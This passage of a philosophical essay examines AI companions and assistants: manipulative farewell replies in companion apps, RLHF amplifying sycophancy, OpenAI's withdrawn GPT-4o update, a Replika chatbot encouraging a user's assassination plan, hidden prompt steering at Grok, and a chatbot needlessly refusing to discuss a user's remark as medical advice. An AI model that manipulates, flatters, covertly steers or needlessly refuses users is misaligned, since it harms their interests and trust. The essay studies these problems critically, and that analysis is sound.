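De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for conflict between companies and users when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a signal that they are about to go. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

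The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers collected 200 replies to this goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained emotional manipulation, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon or a claim to need her. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

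A companion app can respond politely when a user says goodbye, as Flourish does. The test doesn't show that the other companies wrote or intended the manipulative replies. Character.ai, for example, offers characters that its users create, and a model playing a clingy character may well respond to a goodbye in a clingy way. But a company can profit from such replies by leaving them in place.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot that imitated a companion app. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the averages.

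| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

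People stayed about six times as long after the hint as after an ordinary goodbye, and the hint didn't make them more inclined to quit the app. A company that wants to hold its users' attention therefore has good reason to prefer it to the cruder tactics, which risk driving customers away.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led some participants to send more messages without staying longer. Greater enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. After the chatbot pretended to restrain one participant, they offered to talk again that evening.

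An extra minute and a half does little harm, and these participants were being paid to talk to a chatbot they had just started using. The results are better evidence of manipulation than of mind invasion. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It relied on curiosity that people already had, and the polite replies suggest that manners also help to keep people talking. Guilt explained none of the effect. We might expect guilt in someone whom an app had taught to feel responsible for it, and De Freitas and colleagues allow that guilt might matter more in longer and more intimate relationships.

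### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

Mind invasion takes time, so longer trials are more relevant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

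By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused either change. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

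The random assignment gives better evidence about design. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Yet after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice group was less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. The adjustment makes the comparison of voice and text harder to interpret, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer. Even so, the results count against assuming that a warmer chatbot must create more dependence.

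A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people either to chat with Replika every day for three weeks or to do a control activity without AI. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the control group played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

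This result weakens premise 2 as a general claim. It suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed little to the drop in socialising in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and it doesn't support the idea that companions are especially addictive. But a trial of 183 people could easily miss a modest effect or a rare but serious one. People who agree to chat with Replika for a study may also differ from those who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

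The trial offers some support for premise 1. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. The researchers found no such pattern among those who played word games.

There is even less evidence on lost skills. Fang and colleagues measured how much participants socialised, not how good they were at it. Either can change without the other. For example, someone could see her friends as often as before but become less patient with them.

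### Relief from loneliness

Many users say that AI companions help them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that companions are available at any hour for little or no money, and that users needn't worry about annoying them. Muldoon and Parke, who are critical of the industry, acknowledge thousands of positive reviews, as well as research in which companions relieved loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found the same effect, and attribute the relief to people feeling heard.

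AI companions may give some people practical help as well as comfort. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that they can help older people keep track of medication and appointments, and that people with social anxiety or autism can use them to practise conversation. Such practice would build the skills that Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne expect companions to erode.

*Tool or Companion?* (Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes short-term relief of loneliness and better mood among users of AI companions, but also reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Both can be true, because a companion can help most of its users and seriously harm a few. Nobody yet knows how common the harms are, and BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities* (2025) reports a call for studies to find out.

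Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about some users. Whether scaffolding is hostile depends on what it does to the person who uses it. A widow who talks to a companion app when she can't sleep, and sees her family as often as before, may lose nothing that matters to her. The same app could be a hostile scaffold for a man who stops answering his friends' messages because talking to the app is easier.

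### Does the invader become part of the mind?

Something can shape a person's mind without being part of it. An employee may learn at her office to feel uneasy about unanswered messages, and that unease is part of her mind even though the office is not. Similarly, if a user learns from a companion app to feel guilty about logging off, the guilt is part of the user's mind, but the app may still be outside it.

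The app could still qualify on other grounds. A companion app that someone turns to whenever she is upset meets the conditions of constant use and easy access. The condition of automatic endorsement is harder to apply, because comfort isn't information that she can accept or check. If we replace it with the kind of trust that Colombetti and Krueger describe, she only has to be confident that the app will make her feel better, and an addicted user may have more of that confidence than anyone. Invasion could then help create the reliance that extension requires, so a company that deliberately made its users dependent would strengthen the case for counting its product as part of their minds.

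However, companion apps are in one way harder to count as part of a user's mind than writing assistants are. Much of their appeal is the impression that somebody else is listening, and people who say goodbye to an app are treating it as another person. A user who experiences a companion's replies as someone else's words has less reason to regard them as her own thoughts than a writer who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence. This doesn't rule companions out, since Clark and Chalmers were open to counting other people as part of a person's mind.

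The user does the thinking whether or not the app is part of her mind. If the app is outside her mind, a company may still have helped to cultivate the feelings that accompany her thinking. If it is inside, part of the process runs on the company's computers and follows the company's instructions. Slaby draws on Edwin Hutchins's account of ship navigation, in which the crew and their instruments together do what no sailor does alone, and applies it to the mood of a group. His work suggests that a user and her companion app might similarly produce a train of thought that belongs to the pair, whereas under the extended mind thesis, the thinking is hers.

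In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that designers should model AI as part of the user's self. They want people to keep responsibility for goals and value judgements while AI contributes abilities such as recognising patterns and combining information quickly. They also warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without reflection. But a person can keep setting her own goals and still be the victim of an invasion if the system has influenced what she wants. The man who now prefers his companion to his friends decides for himself how to spend each evening. If the company asks whether he is satisfied, he may sincerely say yes, but his answer will partly reflect preferences its product helped to create.

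## Approval and the gap between momentary and reflective interests

A man who prefers his companion app to his friends may enjoy every conversation with it and still wish, looking back on the year, that he had spent it differently. His momentary interest is what he wants or approves of while using the app. His reflective interest is what he would endorse after informed reflection on his wants. A company that trains an assistant on its users' approval measures only their momentary interests.

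### Three accounts of reflective interest

Suppose a woman asks her assistant about her business plan for a café. The rent is too high for the number of customers she expects, but the assistant calls the plan excellent, and she is delighted. Philosophers would explain in different ways why the praise might not be in her interest.

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. In an account based on this idea, a person's reflective interest lies in the desires they want to act on. The woman may be embarrassed by how much she enjoys praise and want to be someone who seeks out criticism. If so, the flattery satisfies a desire she would rather not act on.

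In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton instead proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. On this account, the flattery doesn't serve the woman's interests even if she is at ease with her love of praise, because she would want to hear about the rent if she knew it was a problem.

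A third account identifies reflective interests with preferences that are stable over time, so what a person wants on most days and in most moods counts for more than what she wants for ten minutes. Stable preferences are the easiest for a company to measure, because it can ask her again next week. But next week the woman may be just as pleased with the praise and not regret it until the café is losing money.

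Each account has a weakness. Desires about desires can come from the same influences as the desires they concern, as when an intern at an enthusiastic company comes to want to be enthusiastic. Nobody can consult a fully informed version of herself. A preference can be stable because the person never discovers the mistake it rests on.

### What training on ratings rewards

Developers often train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. It then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how the assistant behaved before this training.

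The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

*P*(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If two answers have the same score, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater chooses A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The developer looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

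The formula doesn't account for anything that happens after the comparison. A rater who likes the praise for the café plan never finds out whether the café makes money. Careful raters may well notice the rent and prefer the answer that mentions it, and training on their choices then produces better advice. But if raters miss it, the reward model will learn to score praise highly.

A rater's state at the time, such as stress or fatigue, may also affect the scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, rewrite the formula so that each score depends on that state. The reward model then learns an average over all the states. Random differences in state largely cancel out in a big enough dataset, but if working conditions push most raters the same way, for example towards answers that offer quick reassurance, collecting more ratings won't remove the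 bias. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not shown that the effect occurs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In the idealised version of training they analyse, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer optimises for that score.

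Suppose that an assistant initially agrees with users' mistaken beliefs in 20% of its answers, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then scores about 0.41 higher, and each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 60/40, or 1.5. With *β* = 1, the assistant agrees in 27% of its answers, and with *β* = 5, in 65%. The raters' mild preference is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from stronger optimization.

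Optimization amplifies a tendency the original model already has, so it could not have amplified sycophancy in a model that never agreed with mistaken beliefs. Training on ratings does not always increase sycophancy, because raters who reliably reward corrections discourage it. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops the training from making sycophancy worse while changing the trained model as little as possible.

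### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

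The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the user feedback contributed to the sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's account, the company gave the new model to a small number of users before release and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in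 GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

Companies can also infer what users want from their behavior, such as how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

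Their model concerns feeds of posts or videos and divides the user in two. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. After each item, the user automatically goes on to the next if the item appealed to system 1. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. The model has four parameters:

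- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".

System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, system 1 may keep the user there for a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So for a user who visits at all,

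engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The table uses *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants five items on average. It shows what happens as the company makes the items more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wants | Extra items | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
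| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | She stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, engagement nearly doubles and her welfare falls by four-fifths. When *p* passes about 0.83, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops using the product. A company that judged by engagement would see steady improvement followed by a sudden loss.

Engagement could also have risen to 9 because the items held her interest for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 8/9, she wants nine items, sees nine and has a welfare of 9. The company sees the same behaviour during a session in both cases. Moreish items can also be more valuable to system 2, in which case making them more moreish benefits her up to a point.

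We can apply the model to an assistant by treating each exchange as an item. An answer that ends by offering a surprising fact may prompt a user to reply before she has considered whether she wants to go on. In the model, she can protect herself by staying away, but that is harder with an assistant. Someone who relies on it for her tax return can't easily give it up, even if it also wastes her evenings.

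### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They gave 11 models questions about personal problems and recorded how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

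The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. The table shows how the flattering version changed participants' average ratings, compared with the disapproving one.

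| Participants' rating | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

The flattery also affected what people wrote. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

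Participants nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more inclined to come back for similar advice (about 13% more in the experiment with real conflicts). Some called the flattering model "objective" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

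Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people self-righteous and how much from criticism making them contrite. Neutral replies wouldn't have solved this easily, since the researchers found that people often took them as approval. Repairing a conflict also isn't always in a person's reflective interest. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the crowd had judged the participant's side to be wrong, but a participant who discussed her own conflict may have had good reason not to apologise.

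### Conversations that users rate highly and may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conflicts between approval and users' own values in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions go against those values. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which arises when, for example, an assistant confirms a user's delusion or a user asks it to make her moral judgements for her.

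Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The assistant usually validated what the user already believed, rather than fabricating something, and the user built on its agreement.

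The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant drafted, then told the assistant "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief.

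We would expect this contrast if people can only rate an assistant lower for harm they have noticed. It also shows where the accounts of reflective interest differ. Someone who regrets a message an hour later had a preference that didn't last, so the stability account explains what went wrong. But someone who comes away wrongly convinced that her colleagues are spying on her may be grateful to the assistant for months, and may be glad to be the sort of person who sees through them. Only an account based on what she would want if she knew the facts, such as Railton's, explains why the conversation harmed her.

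The ratings are limited evidence because they cover whole conversations, few users give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. Sharma and colleagues also used Claude to classify the conversations, though its classifications mostly agreed with people's.

Users' high ratings of disempowering answers also don't always lead to worse training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, and drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answers that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. The selection didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did little to filter them out.

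None of these measurements gives a rate of sycophancy for the assistants people were using in late 2026. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 60% of the conversations from December 2025. Newer models may flatter less, since developers now know about the problem and can test for it. But in their 2026 experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tested. A developer that trains on ratings therefore has to keep correcting for the bias in those ratings.

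### Delusions that a user and a chatbot sustain together

In the worst cases, a user's delusion grows over months as the chatbot agrees with it. In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that such a delusion can be distributed across the user and the chatbot. She draws on distributed cognition, a family of theories that includes the extended mind thesis. In her version, thinking is always entangled with people and things, and thoughts vary in how far they are spread across them.

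Osler distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the chatbot introduces the error. She imagines an Otto who stores his memories with a chatbot instead of a notebook. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, it includes a museum that doesn't exist, and he sets off to find a place he now seems to remember. In the second, the user introduces the error and the chatbot sustains it.

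Her main example of the second is Jaswant Singh Chail, who spent weeks in December 2021 talking to a Replika companion he called Sarai. He told it he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied that it was impressed, called his plan wise and assured him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, where police arrested him. A psychiatric assessment found that he had psychosis.

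According to Osler, Chail used Sarai to store and develop his plans, much as he might have used a journal, but he also treated it as a companion whose agreement made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality. A friend would probably have been alarmed by the plans, and a journal could not have agreed with him.

Chail's case shows that a chatbot can encourage a delusion, but it is weaker evidence that the delusion was partly in the chatbot. Chail told the police officer who met him in the castle grounds that he was there to kill the Queen, so by then he could act on the belief without consulting Sarai, the chatbot. Sarai was more plausibly part of the process by which he developed his plan. Someone who takes the embedded view could instead say that Sarai was a bad influence on his thinking, and the transcripts would fit either description.

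Sarai's two functions also conflict. We ask other people whether they can hear a strange noise because their hearing is independent of ours. If Chail had experienced Sarai's replies as his own thoughts, its agreement would not have reassured him, just as remembering something twice doesn't make it more likely to be true. A sycophantic chatbot seems to offer a second opinion but mostly repeats the user's own, so if Sarai would have agreed with Chail whether he was right or wrong, its agreement was not evidence that he was right.

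This makes sycophantic answers strong candidates for extension under the trust-and-glue conditions. People readily endorse what they already believe, so flattery meets the automatic endorsement condition more easily than criticism does. The woman with the café plan accepts the praise at once but would have questioned a warning about the rent.

### Temptation and profit

A craving for chocolate cake serves a person's momentary interest and not her reflective one, but it is part of her mind even when she wishes she didn't have it. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise place both system 1 and system 2 inside the user, though they side with system 2 about what is good for her. By the parity principle, then, we can't exclude an assistant or its flattery from a user's mind on the grounds that the flattery serves her momentary interest and not her reflective one.

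Inga's recall of the advertised restaurant is her own even though the restaurant profits from it. An assistant that flatters its users differs in that the company that profits from it also builds it. To test whether the profit matters, suppose a charity and a company train identical assistants on identical ratings. The charity earns nothing and believes that high ratings mean good advice, while the company has noticed that flattered customers renew their subscriptions. The two assistants play the same role in their users' thinking, so a functionalist who counts one as part of a user's mind has to count the other. Someone who thinks that history determines function also has little reason to separate them, because both developers selected answers that raters liked.

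Profit does affect how the developer responds once it discovers the gap. The charity has good reason to close it, while the company may lose money by doing so, since people are more likely to return to a model that flatters them. OpenAI withdrew its update within days even though the first users had liked it, so a commercial developer can resist this incentive. But that flattery was conspicuous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could make people uncomfortable. A company has less reason to remove milder flattery that nobody complains about.

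The charity has made a mistake, but a company that knows about the harm and keeps the flattery to get renewals is exploiting its customers. Only the company's assistant would then be hostile scaffolding, although both assistants would leave the woman with the same unaffordable rent.

### The charge of paternalism

A critic may suspect that appeals to reflective interests invite paternalism, which is interfering with people's choices for their own good. The woman asked for an opinion, liked the one she got and clicked the thumbs-up. The critic may ask why a developer who has never met her should decide that she would really have preferred criticism.

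Part of the answer is that, on all three accounts, reflective interests depend on the person's own wants, not on someone else's list of what is good for people. Suppose she has always dreamed of running a café and would gladly lose her savings to do it for a year. Then opening the café is in her reflective interest, even if her bank manager disapproves. Telling her about the rent also takes no choice away from her. An assistant would be paternalistic if it refused to help with the plan, or hid a loan she could get, because it had decided that she shouldn't go ahead.

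Training an assistant on user approval isn't neutral. A host who keeps refilling a guest's bowl of snacks may think he is respecting the guest's wishes, but he is acting on the guest's wish to keep eating and ignoring the wish to stop. A developer that optimizes for thumbs-up ratings makes a similar choice for millions of people, most of whom don't know about it.

The charge is more serious when developers have to guess. Nobody can ask the fully informed version of a user what she wants, so a developer who tries to serve that version may substitute his own values for hers. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant that does this risks disempowering its user, even if it is meant to help, because people have to discover their values for themselves. An assistant would fail unhappy wives if it pressed them all to save their marriages, or if it told them all to leave.

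Developers can reduce the guesswork by asking users what they want. In a calm moment, the woman could tell her assistant to be blunt about her plans, much as a guest might ask the host to keep the chips out of reach. This would let her act on what Frankfurt calls second-order desires. A developer could also ask her to rate advice again a month later, when she may regret following it. The first method can fail because months of flattery may have changed what she asks for, and the second because she can't regret a false belief that she still holds.

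To protect her from false beliefs, the developer has to train the assistant to get the facts right whether or not she likes them. This requires much less guessing about her values. The rent is too high for the expected number of customers whatever she cares about, and she can decide what to do about it.

Sometimes a user wants praise even on reflection. Suppose she writes poems for pleasure, knows they are ordinary, has no plans to publish them, and asks her assistant to admire them anyway. Admiration then serves both her momentary and her reflective interests, so a developer that instructs the assistant to withhold it needs a reason other than her own good.

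## Refusals and policy overrides by the developer

A policy override occurs when a developer's or operator's rule prevails over what the user asks for, whatever the reason for the rule. For example, a user may ask an assistant to admire her poems when its developer has told it not to. In an open refusal, the assistant tells her that it doesn't judge poetry. In a silent omission, it discusses her rhymes but gives no verdict, and she never learns that a rule was the reason. In hidden steering, it follows an instruction she can't see, such as one to interest her in a writing course. The developer can also change the assistant's personality, for example from warm to brisk, or replace the model she is used to.

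### How instructions rank

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns a level of authority to every instruction a model receives, and the higher level prevails when two instructions conflict. In the table, "operators" are the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI calls "developers".

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
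| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages to the model | Only OpenAI |
| Operator | The business that built the product | OpenAI |
| User | The user | OpenAI and the operator |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, for example on style | Anyone, even by implication |

Neither a user nor an operator can lift the rule against helping someone make a bomb. But if a user asks the model to insult her for fun, it should generally oblige, OpenAI explains, because the policy against abuse has less authority than her request. This ranking comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* don't affect the ranking.

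Operators can therefore restrict users a good deal. OpenAI trusts that operators who restrict users too much will lose customers, but this works only if users notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know an operator's instructions exist. Operators may not know about OpenAI's own messages to the model either. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules for ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages operators to do the same but doesn't require it.

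Operators can't remove root-level protections. In October 2025, OpenAI added one that discourages the model from isolating users or making them emotionally reliant on it. A company that builds an AI companion on OpenAI's models can't switch that protection off.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order isn't strict. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it shouldn't manipulate users against their interests. When it declines part of a task, it shouldn't give a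 weaker answer while pretending to have done its best.

Anthropic permits open refusals, including unexplained ones, but rules out many silent omissions. Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave and admit that the models don't always behave that way.

### Overrides in practice

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that one drink now tires him more than several did when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for advice, but at least he knew that it had refused.

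In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Anyone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation could have received an answer that omitted those sources, with no sign that anything was missing. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

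In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Had Grok raised the subject only when someone asked about South Africa, few users would have suspected hidden steering. xAI then started publishing the instructions, which makes such changes easier to catch, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's account of who made this one and why.

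Instructions can also change an assistant's whole manner. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours. The update included an instruction to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

The best-known change to an AI companion's personality came in February 2023, when Luka removed erotic role-play from its Replika app. Many users had paid for the feature. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Companions that used to flirt now changed the subject, and many users complained that the whole character had turned cold. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

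Julian De Freitas and colleagues used Reddit posts and experiments to study users' reactions to the update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users tended to see their companion as a different individual afterward, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old one and to value the new one less. This is good evidence that users were attached to their companions, but weaker evidence that the companions had been part of anyone's mind. People mourn when they lose somebody else, whereas losing a mental ability would show in what they could no longer do.

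Some changes to an assistant's personality are compatible with users' interests. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teaser-style phrases in ChatGPT's answers, such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the hints that kept people talking to a companion app after they had said goodbye.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This was the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn in 2025. OpenAI had first removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. This time it gave 15 days' notice. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) report in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that the decision affected an estimated 800,000 people.

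Retiring a model doesn't have to erase what a user has stored. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 a month later, existing conversations continued on newer models. But the user loses a particular way of working through a problem, which she may have spent months learning to use.

### Refusing on someone else's orders

Inga's memory sometimes fails her, but not on a company's orders. This suggests an argument that doesn't depend on profit or bias. An assistant can refuse its user on somebody else's orders, which no part of a person's mind can do, so an assistant isn't part of its user's mind. If the argument works, it excludes even an assistant that carries no ads and refuses only when it should.

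Oliveira (2025) raises a related doubt in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*. Oliveira thinks the trust-and-glue conditions tacitly assume that the person stays in charge of what she couples herself to, and proposes a further condition, maintainability, which requires her to keep evaluating the external part and keep control of it. A user can hardly do this with instructions she can't see.

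But people don't control everything inside their heads either. The daughter who feels guilty about leaving the family shop can't switch the guilt off. Maintainability would exclude her guilt from her mind if it applied to inner parts, and would conflict with the parity principle if it applied only to outer ones. It is also hard to constantly evaluate a resource while automatically endorsing what it provides. Oliveira's condition works better as advice about which resources are safe to rely on.

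Inner processes often refuse people what they want. A man on a high diving board decides to jump, and his legs won't move. A defender of the argument can answer that his fear isn't obeying anyone, but under hypnosis a mental process can follow someone else's orders. Some highly hypnotisable people, when told that they will forget a list of words until they get a signal, can't recall the words until the signal comes. Suppose a hypnotist does this to Inga with the museum's address. Her memory withholds the address on his instructions until he claps, but it is still her memory. So part of a person's mind can refuse them something on someone else's orders.

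The hypnotist stops intervening, whereas a developer can keep issuing instructions. But if some of Inga's memories were constantly changed, that would be a reason to doubt only that those memories are hers. The rest of her memory would still be hers.

Silent omissions have an even more ordinary counterpart in human memory. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study words in categories such as fruits, then practise recalling some of them. The practice made the other words in the same categories harder to recall. Someone who keeps thinking of the same three restaurants may similarly fail to think of a fourth without noticing that it is missing. A name on the tip of her tongue is more like an open refusal, because she knows she can't recall it.

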